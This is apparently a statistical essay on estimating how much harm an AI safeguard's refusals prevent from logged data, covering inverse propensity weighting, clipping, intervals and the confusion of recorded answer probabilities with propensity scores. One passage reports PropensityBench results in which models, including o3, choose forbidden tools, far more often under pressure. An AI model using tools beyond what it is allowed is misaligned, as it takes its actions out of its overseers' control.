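In any single log, chance decides how many dangerous requests got an answer. When harm is rare, the variance of the estimate is close to the sum of the squared contributions of the harms. For the harm prevented, each ordinary harm contributes 1/9 and each flagged one contributes 9:

720 × (1/9)² + 400 × 9² ≈ 9 + 32,400

The standard error of the 3,680 is the square root of this variance, about 180. The 400 harms with weight 10 (9 once we subtract the harm that occurred) account for more than 99.9% of the variance. If the system had answered flagged accounts only one time in a hundred, the log would contain about 40 such harms with weight 100, and the standard error would be about 630.

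Analysts often summarise uneven weights by an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision:

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size over the answered requests is 100,000² / 288,889, or about 34,600 out of 74,000. This figure overstates the precision of the harm estimate because the formula ignores outcomes, and here the requests most likely to lead to harm have the largest weights. Applying the same formula to the contributions of the harms gives 3,680² / 32,409, or about 418. The estimate is about as precise as a simple count of 418 harms, with a relative error of about 5%.

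Even this standard error is too small if the system makes one random choice per account and keeps it. If the 400 harms came from 100 accounts with four harms each, each account would contribute 36 to the estimate, and the standard error would double to 360. The analyst should then add up the contributions within each account before squaring the totals.

Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, proved that no formula using the same data can beat inverse propensity weighting by more than a constant factor in the worst case, if the same features hardly ever recur and no reliable model of the outcome is available. But the constant in their lower bound is 1/700, which leaves a lot of room for practical improvement, and they showed that even a moderately good outcome model reduces the variance.

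### Self-normalised weights

The weights of the answered requests should add up to the number of requests, but in a particular log they may not. Suppose the system happened to answer 2,100 flagged requests instead of 2,000, and harm followed 420 of them. The plain estimate of harm under "answer everything" rises from 4,800 to 5,000, but the weights now add up to 101,000, which is a sign that flagged accounts are over-represented. The self-normalised estimate, also called the Hájek estimate, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of requests:

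Σ wY / Σ w

This gives a harm rate of 5,000/101,000, or 4,950 harms per 100,000 requests, which is a little closer to the truth.

*Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (Khan and Ugander, 2021) gives an example with a much larger benefit. Ten units all have an outcome of 1. Nine of them each have a 50% chance of entering the sample, and the tenth has a chance of one in 100,000. If the tenth enters, the plain estimate of the average is about 10,000, although every outcome is 1. The self-normalised estimate is exactly 1, because the huge weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

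Self-normalising introduces a bias because the denominator is now random too. Spear, Komorowski and colleagues note in *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* that this bias vanishes as the log grows. In the example log the bias is about a quarter of one harm, but the gain in precision is also small. The standard error of the 4,800 estimate is 202 with plain weights and 194 with self-normalised ones.

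Self-normalising helps most when outcomes are high where p is low, as they are under a good safeguard. Khan and Ugander explain that the best correction in that case is even stronger than dividing by Σ w, and they estimate its strength from the data. In the log with 2,100 flagged answers, the weights sum to 1,000 more than the number of requests, and Khan and Ugander's method subtracts about 0.19 harms for each unit of the excess. The result is 4,809, very close to the true 4,800. The standard error falls to about 184, again with a bias that disappears in large logs. The method needs no information beyond A, Y and p.

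### Clipped weights

Clipping limits the variance more bluntly, by capping every weight at some value U. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and colleagues (2023), in *Double Clipping*, a paper from Amazon Music, prove that the resulting bias is always downward when outcomes can't be negative, and that it comes only from the clipped records. For "answer everything", the estimate loses a share 1 − Up of the potential harm from each request whose weight exceeds U. In the example log, this does a great deal of damage:

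| Cap on the weights | Estimated harms prevented | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,680 | 180 |
| 5 | 1,680 | 80 |
| 2 | 480 | 20 |

Clipped estimates have much narrower confidence intervals, but the intervals are centered on the wrong value. With a cap of 2, an ordinary 95% interval would run from about 440 to 520 and miss the true value by more than 3,000. Some analysts drop the heavily weighted records. Here that would leave 800 expected harms under "answer everything", and subtracting the 1,120 that occurred would suggest that refusals caused 320 harms.

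Clipping is popular in recommendation systems, where it may do less damage. A music service seldom plays songs it expects a listener to dislike, so the largest weights tend to go to songs that would have received few clicks anyway. But a safeguard is least likely to answer the requests it considers most dangerous, so the largest weights go to the requests for which refusing matters most, and clipping discards most of the information from those requests.

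Clipping in effect changes the target policy. A cap of 5 gives 2,800 harms, the same figure as the policy that answers flagged accounts half the time. An analyst who reports this figure as the harm under "answer everything" is reporting the harm under a different policy.

Lichtenberg and colleagues propose to offset the bias by raising very small weights to a floor as well as lowering large ones. This reduced the total error in their simulations, but it doesn't help here. Under "answer everything", every answered request has a weight of at least 1, so the floor, which is at most 1, affects only refusals. A refusal adds nothing to the estimate if no harm followed it, and if harm did follow, there is no reason why adding that harm should cancel the bias. A clipped estimate can still serve as a deliberately cautious figure for harm prevented, as long as the company describes it that way.

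### Intervals when a few harms carry the estimate

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the example log, this gives 3,327 to 4,033 harms prevented, or 12.8% to 15.5% of refusals. The interval relies on a normal approximation, which is reasonable with 400 heavily weighted harms.

The 95% interval fails badly in smaller logs. Suppose the log has only 500 requests in the same proportions, so that refusals prevent about 18 harms on average. The chance that no flagged request both gets an answer and leads to harm is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. If that happens and four answers to ordinary requests lead to harm, the estimate is 0.44 and the interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.9. The log then contains none of the harms that would have shown how uncertain the estimate is, so the interval is narrow even though the estimate is far too low. For this reason alone, a nominal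 95% interval would miss the true value at least 13% of the time.

The simplest guaranteed intervals are very wide. Hoeffding's inequality, which Agarwal and Kakade apply to weighted estimates, uses only the largest possible weight. For the 4,800 harms in the full log, it gives a margin of about 4,300 either way. If the variance is known, Bernstein's inequality also uses that and reduces the margin to about 570. The normal approximation gives a margin of 395.

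Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro (2019), in *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits*, developed a compromise. Their method considers every distribution of weights and outcomes that could have produced the log and in which the weights average 1. It keeps each harm rate for which some such distribution fits the data well enough. These distributions can include a heavily weighted harm that the log does not contain, which the normal interval does not account for. The analyst has to know the largest possible weight, which is easy if the system has a fixed minimum probability of answering.

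They tested nominal 95% intervals on 40 datasets converted into logs of this kind, with 60 trials on each. The normal intervals contained the true value 91.2% of the time. The empirical likelihood intervals contained it 97.5% of the time and had almost the same typical width. A third method, which treats every weight as either zero or the maximum, reached 99.6%, but its intervals were typically 2.9 times as wide.

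Empirical likelihood still relies on a large-sample approximation to decide what fits "well enough". In *Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood*, Ouyang, Gong and Bondell (2026) found in simulations that the method's intervals could contain the true value too rarely when the sample was small. A Bayesian version, which turns the same likelihood into a probability distribution over possible values, came closer to the intended coverage. Their simulated logs had weights of up to 10, as in the example here, but the outcome being estimated occurred about 80% of the time under the policies they evaluated, so the simulations are weak evidence about rare harms.

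The safest option for a small log is the method in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which needs no large-sample approximation. It tests whether the true harm rate could be as low as v by tracking a hypothetical gambler who starts with £1 and bets on each request that the weighted outcome will exceed v. If v is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches £20 is at most one in 20. If it does reach £20, the analyst can rule out v with 95% confidence. The method works without knowing the largest weight because a weighted outcome is never below zero, which limits what the gambler can lose on each bet.

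This matters when a few requests have tiny probabilities. Waudby-Smith and colleagues describe a treatment that most patients receive with probability 1/5 but a small high-risk group receives with probability 1/1000. An interval based on Hoeffding's inequality would be as wide as if every weight could be 1,000, whereas theirs adapts to the variation in the data.

They also show how to build a direct interval for the difference between a target policy and the logging policy. For "answer everything", each request contributes (w − 1)Y to this difference, and summing these contributions gives the formula for harm prevented. A direct interval is better than separate ones for the 4,800 and the 1,120 because, with normal intervals, its margin is 353, while the separate margins add up to about 460.

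Because the gambler's guarantee holds at every moment, a company can check the interval as often as it likes and stop when the result is clear. An ordinary interval loses its guarantee if the company keeps collecting data until it gets the answer it wants. The safeguard may also change during the study, as long as the log records the probability that applied to each request. But the basic betting interval assumes that the harm rate under the target policy stays constant, and it missed the true value in a simulation where the rate changed abruptly. If attackers are changing their methods, the company should use the version that Waudby-Smith and colleagues designed for a moving average, which allows the rate to change in any way.

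## What the propensity score is and what it is mistaken for

Weighting by 1/p requires a log that records p for every request. If p was not recorded, an analyst can still estimate a propensity score, which is the chance of an answer given only the logged features. The propensity score is easy to confuse with p, partly because many papers use the same name for both. Several other numbers in AI safety work also have similar names or look like the chance of an answer.

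### The 1983 definition

The term comes from Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*. They defined the score as the probability that someone receives a treatment, given the recorded features of that person. For refusals, the treatment is an answer:

e(X) = P(A = 1 | X)

A fair comparison of answered and refused requests should compare requests with similar features, but when X contains dozens of features, hardly any two requests match on all of them. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that an analyst can instead match on a single number, the propensity score e(X).

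This works because the score balances X. Among requests with the same score, the answered and the refused ones have the same distribution of X. To see why, note that e(X) is calculated from X, so it adds nothing to what X already tells us:

P(A = 1 | X, e(X)) = P(A = 1 | X) = e(X)

Averaging over all requests with the same score gives P(A = 1 | e(X)) = e(X) as well. Among those requests, the rest of X doesn't change the chance of an answer, so A and X are independent.

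Suppose 1,000 questions about network security and 4,000 about chemistry all have a score of 0.6. On average, the system answers 600 of the security questions and 2,400 of the chemistry questions, and refuses the other 400 security questions and 1,600 chemistry questions. Chemistry makes up 80% of both the answered and the refused questions.

Rosenbaum and Rubin also proved that adjusting for the score removes confounding if adjusting for all of X would. The condition, which they call strong ignorability, is that among requests with the same X, the chance of an answer doesn't depend on Y(1) or Y(0), and that this chance is always strictly between 0 and 1. Then

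P(A = 1 | Y(1), Y(0), e(X))

= E[P(A = 1 | Y(1), Y(0), X) | Y(1), Y(0), e(X)]

= E[e(X) | Y(1), Y(0), e(X)]

= e(X)

so among requests with equal scores, the dangerous ones are as likely to get an answer as the harmless ones. If harm follows 1% of the answers about security and 6% of those about chemistry, it follows 5% of the 3,000 answers overall. Applying that 5% to the 2,000 refusals gives 100 harms, the same as working out the two topics separately (4 and 96).

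Only the third line of the proof needs X to be enough, because it replaces P(A = 1 | Y(1), Y(0), X) with e(X). This step fails in the example log, where all requests have the same X and a score of 0.74, but the system answers only 1,120 (23%) of the 4,800 requests that would lead to harm if answered. Rosenbaum and Rubin wrote that X "may not include all covariates used to make treatment assignments". In that case, the definition and the balancing result still apply, but the score no longer removes the confounding.

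The University of Oxford's *Propensity scores*, a chapter of lecture notes, calls the phrase "the propensity score" misleading because each set of features has its own score. In the example log, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1 if X includes the account flag, and all are 0.74 if it doesn't. Both sets are correct propensity scores, but only the scores that use the flag remove the confounding.

In a randomised trial the score is known in advance. Otherwise the analyst has to estimate it. If X has only a few values, the analyst can use the share of requests answered at each value. But Rosenbaum and Rubin point out that when X has many values, each occurs about once, so this share is 0 or 1 for most of them. This is true of the text of requests, so in practice the analyst fits a model, often a logistic regression, that predicts A from X.

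### The score averages the recorded probabilities

Among requests with the same X and the same recorded probability p, the system answers a share p. Averaging over the different values of p gives

e(X) = E[p | X]

In the example log this is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, although no request in the log had a 74% chance of an answer.

Imbens and Rubin define the score as this kind of average in *A Classification of Assignment Mechanisms*. In one of their examples, there are two people with no recorded features, and the person with more to gain always gets the treatment. Barring a tie, one person's probability of treatment is 1 and the other's is 0, so the score, which averages the two, is 1/2 for both.

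A safeguard can produce the same pattern. If it always answered requests from ordinary accounts and always refused those from flagged ones, and the log left out the flag, the score would be 0.8 for every request. An analyst would see a substantial chance of both actions and wrongly conclude that there was overlap.

The probability p and its average given X are equal when X contains everything that affects p. Much of the work on recommendation and advertising assumes this, so there is little reason to use separate names. *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* (Narita, Yasui and Yata, 2019) calls the average given X "the logging policy or the propensity score", and also uses "propensity scores" for the system's own choice probabilities. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (Zhan, Hadad and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for the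 probability with which the system randomised, which depends only on recorded information.

*PUID* (Li, 2026), a paper on recommender systems, distinguishes the "nominal" propensity, which depends only on observed features, from the "true" propensity, which also depends on hidden ones. It restates an earlier theorem that weighting can be biased even if the analyst estimates the nominal propensity perfectly.

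| Source | Name for p | Name for the average of p given X |
|---|---|---|
| Imbens and Rubin | unit-level assignment probability | propensity score |
| Narita and colleagues | choice probability or propensity score | logging policy or propensity score |
| Zhan and colleagues | propensity score | no separate name |
| Li | true propensity | nominal propensity |

A reader who learns from one of these papers that "propensity scores" make the estimate unbiased may mistakenly fit a model to the log and use its output as p. A better model won't fix this. *Interval Estimation of Individual-Level Causal Effects Under Unobserved Confounding* (2018) includes a simulation in which the chance of treatment depends on one observed feature and a hidden coin toss. When the observed feature is zero, the chance is 82% or 38%, depending on the coin. A logistic regression fitted to the simulated data essentially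 estimates the average of the two, 60%.

### Risk scores and target policies

A safety classifier often gives each request a risk score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the request is to be harmful. Subtracting this score from 1 does not give the chance that the system answers. That chance is the propensity score, which describes what the system does and involves no outcome variables, as Rosenbaum and Rubin (2023) point out in *Propensity scores in the design of observational studies for causal effects*.

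Suppose the system answers every request whose risk score is below 0.5 and refuses the rest. A request with a risk score of 0.3 then has a probability of being answered of p = 1, not 0.7. If there are 10,000 such requests, the system answers them all, and weighting each by 1/0.7 would make them count as about 14,300. The mistake is worse above the threshold. A risk score of 0.6 would suggest a 40% chance of an answer, but the system never answers such requests, so the log contains no answers to weight.

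The risk score is still worth logging. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) proved that any function of X balances X if the propensity score can be computed from it. If the system answers 95% of requests with a risk score below 0.5 and 5% of the others, and nothing else affects whether it answers, then an analyst can safely compare answered and refused requests with the same risk score. So grouping requests by risk score can be valid even though dividing by it is wrong. Grouping is no longer enough if the model also declines some requests that the classifier let through, for reasons the risk score doesn't reflect.

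The target policy's probability of answering, π, goes in the numerator of the weight. A company can easily confuse π with p if it never stored p and tries to recreate it by running old requests through its current safeguard. If the safeguard has changed since those requests were logged, this produces the new policy's probabilities.

Suppose the current safeguard always answers ordinary accounts and answers flagged ones half the time. Dividing the harms in the example log by these probabilities gives 720 + 400/0.5 = 1,520 harms under "answer everything", instead of the correct 4,800. The estimate of harm prevented falls from 3,680 to 400.

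### The probability of a stock refusal

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Anyone with access to these probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to start its reply with a particular phrase, so the probability of a typical refusal phrase can be mistaken for the probability that the model refuses.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) did something like this in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Their proxy for refusal was the log-probability that the reply begins with "I can't", counting both ways of typing the apostrophe. They also generated full replies to 11,000 prompts and had a language model and human reviewers label them, which gave 3,516 refusals to compare with the proxy.

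The paper reports that the proxy accounts for about 88% of the refusals and has an AUROC of 0.764. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt gets a higher value than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. At 0.764, the proxy puts nearly one pair in four in the wrong order. That may be good enough for studying what goes on inside a model, which was the paper's purpose.

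The log-probability isn't good enough for weighting, which needs actual probabilities as well as the right order. Habibi and colleagues note that it is very low even for prompts that the model refuses. In one experiment, they predicted it from the model's internal features, and a cutoff of about −28, or a probability of less than one in a trillion, best separated refused from answered prompts. An analyst who took such values literally would set p to almost exactly 1 for every request. Each answer would then stand only for itself, and refusals would appear to prevent nothing.

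Adding more refusal phrases helps only up to a point. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing unnecessary refusals, adds up the probabilities of a fixed list of openings. The list includes "No,", which can also begin a helpful answer to a yes-or-no question. It also has both "I cannot" and "I cannot fulfill this request", so the sum counts some replies twice and isn't strictly a probability. No list of phrases covers requests that a separate classifier blocks before the model starts writing.

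Anyone who uses such a proxy should report how well it tracks labelled refusals on the company's own traffic. The AUROC is a start, but a calibration check is more relevant. The system should have refused about 30% of the requests to which the proxy gives a 30% chance of refusal.

### Propensities in safety evaluations

In AI safety, "propensity" usually has nothing to do with weighting. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use it for systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour, such as risk aversion, and rate them from −3 to +3. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, provide tests for 28 such tendencies, including altruism and Machiavellianism. They distinguish what a system tends to do (its propensities) from what it can do (its capabilities).

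"Propensity" often refers to a model's tendency to misbehave. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes "unsafe propensities" as tendencies that nobody explicitly taught the model and that conflict with its intended use or with safety standards. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how often a model chooses tools it shouldn't use. OpenAI's o3 did so 2.2% of the time in standard tests, but models with low rates in those tests reached rates as high as 59.3% under pressure.

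These figures describe a model's behaviour over a whole set of test prompts, whereas a propensity score is the probability that a deployed system will answer a request with particular features. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues mention "propensity score" as a name for a benchmark's summary statistic, so someone searching a company's documents for the term could easily find the wrong number.

Using a test average as the propensity score would be a serious mistake. The Llama model in the study by Habibi and colleagues refused 62.7% of harmful prompts, and an evaluation might well report that figure as the model's propensity to refuse. If that figure is applied to every dangerous request in a log, each answer gets a weight of 2.7, whether the model answers that kind of request nearly always or almost never.

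### Balance on the logged features

After estimating a score, analysts usually check that weighting by it makes the answered and refused requests look alike in X. This is a good test of the model that produced the score, but it can't reveal an imbalance in anything outside X. In the example log, all requests have the same X, so the two groups match perfectly on X before weighting, but flagged accounts sent 2.7% of the answered requests and 69% of the refused ones. Weighting by an estimated score balances only the features used to estimate it, whereas deciding refusals by coin toss would have balanced the flag too.

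*Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) shows a weakness in two standard checks on logged data. Both pass automatically if the analyst estimated the probabilities by counting actions in the same log. One check compares how often the system took each action with how often the probabilities imply it should have. The other tests whether the weights average 1. In the example log, the 74,000 answers each have a weight of 1/0.74, so their weights add up to exactly 100,000.

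Jeunen and London simulated two million records from a system that chose between two recommendations using a feature missing from the log. Weighting with the estimated propensity scores made the worse recommendation look better unless the system had chosen almost at random, and the checks did not detect the error.

### Refusals that are too easy to predict

People who build predictive models are used to treating a higher AUROC as better, but a propensity model isn't there to predict refusals as well as possible. Here are three versions of the example log:

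| Log | AUROC of the score | Estimated harms prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Flag missing | 0.5 | 394 |
| Flag included | 0.83 | 3,680 |
| Flag included, but the system always answers ordinary accounts and always refuses flagged ones | 1 | no estimate possible |

Adding the flag improves both the AUROC and the estimate. But in the last row the prediction is perfect only because there is no overlap. Imbens and Rubin give the example of a drug trial in which all the men get the drug and none of the women do, so sex predicts treatment perfectly.

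Near-perfect prediction can also mean that the model has memorised the log. It then gives every answered request a score and a weight close to 1, so the estimated harm prevented is close to zero however much harm the policy actually prevents. Testing the model on requests it wasn't fitted to distinguishes memorisation from missing overlap. If it still predicts almost every refusal, overlap is missing.

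Li's *PUID* uses predictability in nearly the opposite way, assuming that hidden confounding is weak wherever the observed features predict well which items a user interacts with. This is somewhat reasonable, because if X nearly determines the decision, hidden inputs can change it for only a few requests, but those few may largely determine the estimate.

Suppose a system receives 10,000 questions about growing a virus and answers only 100, all from verified researchers, but the log doesn't show who is verified. A model that always predicts a refusal is right 99% of the time. No harm follows the 100 answers. Each answer has a weight of 100, so the analyst concludes that answering all 10,000 questions would have been harmless.

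## When the recorded probability is needed and when an estimated score is enough

Dividing by the recorded probability p gives the right harm rate on average, even if the log is missing an input that affected the system's decisions. Dividing by the propensity score e(X) generally does so only if the log contains every such input. A well-known result in econometrics supports using an estimated score even when the true one is known, but it assumes that no such input is missing, and refusal logs often violate that assumption.

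### Why p works when an input is missing

Suppose the safeguard calculates p from the logged features X and a hidden input U, such as the account's history, then draws a random number to decide whether to answer. The draw has nothing to do with whether an answer would lead to harm, so among requests with the same X and U

P(A = 1 | X, U, Y(1)) = p

The earlier proof for a single request therefore still applies. Among requests with the same X, U and Y(1), the average of AY/p is p × Y(1)/p = Y(1). Averaging over all requests then gives E[Y(1)], the harm rate under "answer everything".

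The system used U to calculate p, but the analyst needs only p and doesn't have to know what U was, because U appears nowhere else in the calculation. The proof makes no assumptions about which requests are dangerous or how users behave. Apart from overlap and correct harm labels, it requires only that the software decided the final action by a random draw with probability p, which engineers can check.

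Ma, Wang and Narayanaswamy (2019), in *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning*, illustrate this with a well-known dataset on kidney stones. Open surgery cured 78% of the patients who had it, and a less invasive puncture cured 83%. But 77% of patients with large stones had surgery, compared with 24% of those with small stones, and large stones are harder to cure. Ma and colleagues deleted the stone size and treated these surgery rates as recorded probabilities. Weighting by them gives a cure rate of 83.3% if everyone had surgery and 77.9% if everyone had the puncture, so surgery is the better treatment.

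A model that predicted cures from the treatment alone wrongly estimated surgery's cure rate at 78.0%, with a margin of error of only 1.6 percentage points. The weighted estimate was correct, but its margin of error was 5.0 points.

### What happens with e(X)

Dividing by e(X) leaves p in the numerator with nothing to cancel it:

E[AY/e(X)] = E[pY(1)/e(X)]

Subtracting the correct value, E[Y(1)], gives the error:

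E[Cov(p, Y(1) | X) / e(X)]

Cov(p, Y(1) | X) is the covariance of p and Y(1) among requests with the same X. It is negative if the requests that would lead to harm had a lower chance of an answer. If the covariance isn't zero, the estimate is wrong unless errors for different kinds of request happen to cancel.

In the example log, all requests have the same X, and the log omits the account flag. The covariance is −0.0243, and dividing by the score of 0.74 gives an error of −0.0329, or 3,286 missing harms per 100,000 requests:

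| Weights | Harms if all answered | Harms prevented | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/p, recorded | 4,800 | 3,680 | 1 |
| 1/0.74, estimated | 1,514 | 394 | 1 |

When X is identical, the estimated score gives every answer the same weight, so the resulting estimate is no better than one based on the raw harm rate.

The error can make a safeguard appear to prevent less harm when it uses information that the log omits more effectively. Suppose the company lowers the chance of an answer for flagged accounts from 0.1 to 0.01. The refusals now prevent 4,040 harms instead of 3,680. But only 760 harms still occur and the estimated score becomes 0.722, so the estimate of harm prevented falls from 394 to 293.

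### A check that both analyses pass

Analysts often check that the weights average 1, counting each refused request as zero. As the table shows, both analyses pass.

Checking whether the weights average about 1 is a useful test when the probabilities were recorded. London and Joachims designed it, in *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback*, to detect two faults: too little randomness in the logging policy, and recorded probabilities that are wrong because another system filtered the actions afterwards. If the system in the example always refused flagged accounts, the recorded probabilities would give an average weight of 0.8, and the analyst would see that a fifth of the traffic isn't represented among the answered requests. An estimated score of 0.72 would give an average of exactly 1, so the test would miss the problem.

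The reason is that the average weight doesn't involve harm. The chance of an answer given X is e(X) by definition, so

E[A/e(X)] = E[p/e(X)] = E[e(X)/e(X)] = 1

whatever the safeguard did with its hidden inputs. Jeunen and London prove the corresponding result for any target policy. It follows that self-normalising can't remove the error either, since it only divides by a number close to 1.

The set-up of their simulation shows how large the error can be. One recommendation always succeeds with one group of users and never with the other, while the alternative succeeds 70% of the time with everyone. Assume the groups are equally large and the system, which knows each user's group, makes the better choice 90% of the time. Weighting by an estimated score then gives the first recommendation a success rate of 90%, although its true rate if shown to everyone is 50%. Jeunen and London point out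 that the size of the error depends on the true probabilities, so nobody can calculate it from a log that lacks them.

### Finding a hidden input with p

When the log contains p, an analyst can test for this kind of confounding. Among requests with the same X and the same p, the answered ones are a fair sample of all of them. For a given X, the harm rate among answered requests should therefore be the same at every value of p, unless p reflects something about danger that X doesn't. In the example log, harm follows 1% of answers at p = 0.9 and 20% at p = 0.1, although the requests look identical, which is strong evidence of a hidden input.

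Ma and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't use outcomes. The analyst fits a model that predicts the action from X, then uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far its probabilities are from the recorded ones. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and it is about 0.25 for the example log.

The advertising company Criteo published a dataset that includes the probability of each action taken. On this dataset, the test gave a divergence of 0.40, and a more complex model lowered it only to 0.35. This suggested that Criteo's system had used features missing from the published data, and the dataset's creators confirmed it.

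A large divergence may only mean that the model is too crude, or that the hidden input affects refusals but not harm. Comparing harm rates avoids both problems if the requests really do have the same X, but it requires enough harms at each value of p. If an attack on a power grid follows one answer in a million, no company will have enough of these attacks in its logs to make the comparison.

### The case for an estimated score

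However, Rosenbaum and Rubin found evidence in the 1980s that estimated scores can work better than true ones, as Su, Mou and colleagues (2023) recount in *When is the estimated propensity score better?*. This is because an estimated score corrects for chance variation in a particular log.

In the earlier log where the system happened to answer 2,100 flagged requests instead of 2,000, the true weights gave 5,000 harms instead of 4,800. We assume for now that this log includes the account flag. The share of flagged requests that the system answered is 2,100/20,000 = 0.105. Dividing the 420 harms among flagged accounts by 0.105 gives 4,000, and adding the 800 from ordinary accounts gives exactly 4,800.

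Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2003) proved in *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score* that, if the model for the score is flexible enough, weighting by the estimated score reaches the lowest variance that any well-behaved method can achieve in large samples without further assumptions. Weighting by the true score generally gives a higher variance.

Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) explained the gain in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, showing that estimating the score amounts to adding a model of the outcome. When the estimated score is the share of requests answered at each X, the calculation gives the same result as applying the harm rate among answers at that X to every request with that X. Doubly robust estimators do something similar by design.

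The score has to be estimated from the same log as the outcomes. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that using a policy estimated from the same data often gave lower errors than using the true policy or one estimated from separate data. A score fitted to last month's refusals can't correct for the chance variation that left this month's log with 2,100 answers to flagged accounts.

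Narita and colleagues tested the idea on 57,619 records from the Japanese advertising company CyberAgent, whose system chose among four visual designs partly at random. They estimated what the click rate would have been if the system had always shown each user the design with the highest predicted click rate. The estimate was 1.140 ± 0.171 with the true probabilities, in units that hide the company's actual click rates. It was 1.197 ± 0.131 with scores estimated by gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. Across three ways of estimating the score and two policies, the intervals were 7% to 34% narrower with estimated scores than with the true probabilities.

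Narita and colleagues concluded that the new policy would raise the click rate by a statistically significant 10–15%. This conclusion is less convincing than their finding of narrower intervals, because they compared the new policy's interval with a single estimate of the current click rate, which has its own error, and the two policies' intervals overlap. They also had no experiment to show whether the narrower intervals contained the true value as often as they should.

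### The assumption behind it

The theorems of Hirano and colleagues and of Narita and colleagues both assume that, given X, the action is independent of the potential outcomes. This is the main part of Rosenbaum and Rubin's strong ignorability. The assumption is reasonable for CyberAgent, because X consisted of the user and advertisement characteristics that the company's system used to choose actions.

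The example log with the flag missing violates the assumption, so neither theorem applies. Using the estimated score gives a wrong estimate of 1,514 harms with a standard error of about 45, compared with about 200 for the correct estimate of 4,800. The smaller standard error means that another log of the same size would give nearly the same wrong estimate.

Narita and colleagues also prove a stronger result. Even when p varies among requests with the same X, using an estimated e(X) gives a variance no higher than using the recorded p, and usually lower. But their model assumes that this variation depends only on X and chance, so the result doesn't undermine the case for recording p when p depends on the account flag, which is related to harm.

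When the variation in p is irrelevant to harm, using p can greatly increase the variance of the estimate. Suppose a company randomly assigns each request to one of two classifiers with equal probability. One answers with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, so e(X) is 0.5. For rare harms, the variance is roughly proportional to the average of one over the probability used, which is 5.6 with the recorded probabilities but only 2 with the estimated score. Using p still gives a valid estimate, but its variance is about 2.8 times as large, and this ratio doesn't shrink as harm becomes rarer.

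So an analyst who knows that the company assigned the classifiers at random should use e(X) here. Without that knowledge, accepting the wider interval is sensible, because the log may contain too few harms to show whether p is related to danger.

### The gain when harm is rare

When p doesn't vary within X, the benefit of estimating the score depends heavily on how common the outcome is. Take a group of requests with the same X and the same p, and let μ be the harm rate if the system answered them all. The quantity AY/p equals 1/p with probability pμ, and zero otherwise. Its variance per request is therefore

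μ/p − μ²

With the estimated score, the result is simply the harm rate among the answered requests. They make up a share p of the group, so the large-sample variance per request in the group is

μ(1 − μ)/p

The difference is μ²(1 − p)/p. It depends on the square of the harm rate, so it almost vanishes when harm is rare:

| Harm rate if answered | p | Variance with true p | Variance with estimated score | Reduction in standard error |
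|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 18% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 1.96 | 1.60 | 10% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.0199 | 0.0198 | 0.3% |

In Hirano and colleagues' example, p = 0.5 and the extra variance is also the average of the squared outcome rates. Their result is valuable in economics, where the outcome might be whether somebody has a job. For a safeguard whose answers would lead to harm 1% of the time, the improvement is too small to matter. The second row has the same harm rate and p as the flagged accounts, so estimating the score is more useful there.

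In small groups, using the estimated score can make the result less precise, because the share answered is itself a noisy estimate. *On true versus estimated propensity scores for treatment effect estimation* (2023) shows that the true score can have the lower variance when average outcomes are zero. For harm that either happens or doesn't, a rough calculation suggests that estimating the score helps only if a group has more than about one expected harm among its answered requests. With a harm rate of 1% and p = 0.5, that means about 200 requests with the same X.

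### Using p as a feature

An analyst who has p doesn't need to choose between removing the confounding and gaining precision. The solution is to estimate the score from the log as usual, but to include p among the features. The score then becomes

P(A = 1 | X, p) = p

so the model is estimating p itself instead of its average given X. It still fits the share of requests that the system actually answered, which is where the gain in precision comes from.

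Hirano and colleagues recommend something similar when the true score is known, making it the leading term of the fitted model. Herren and Hahn (2020), in *Semi-supervised learning and the question of true versus estimated propensity scores*, use the true score as the only feature. They fit a logistic regression of A on

log(p/(1 − p))

If the recorded probabilities are correct, the intercept should be near 0 and the slope near 1. Clear departures suggest that something is wrong with the recording.

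In the simulations with 100 cases, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.70 with the true score, 0.24 with a score fitted to the ordinary features, and 0.22 with a score fitted to the true score. With 250 cases, the two fitted scores gave equal standard deviations. The outcome was a continuous quantity that varied in every case, so the differences would be much smaller for rare harms.

In the example log, with the flag missing and p recorded, the method means counting the share of requests answered at each value of p. For the log with 2,100 answers to flagged accounts, it estimates that answering all requests would have led to 4,800 harms, the same estimate as if the log had included the flag. The standard error of harm prevented falls from about 180 to about 163, an improvement that would otherwise require about a fifth more data.

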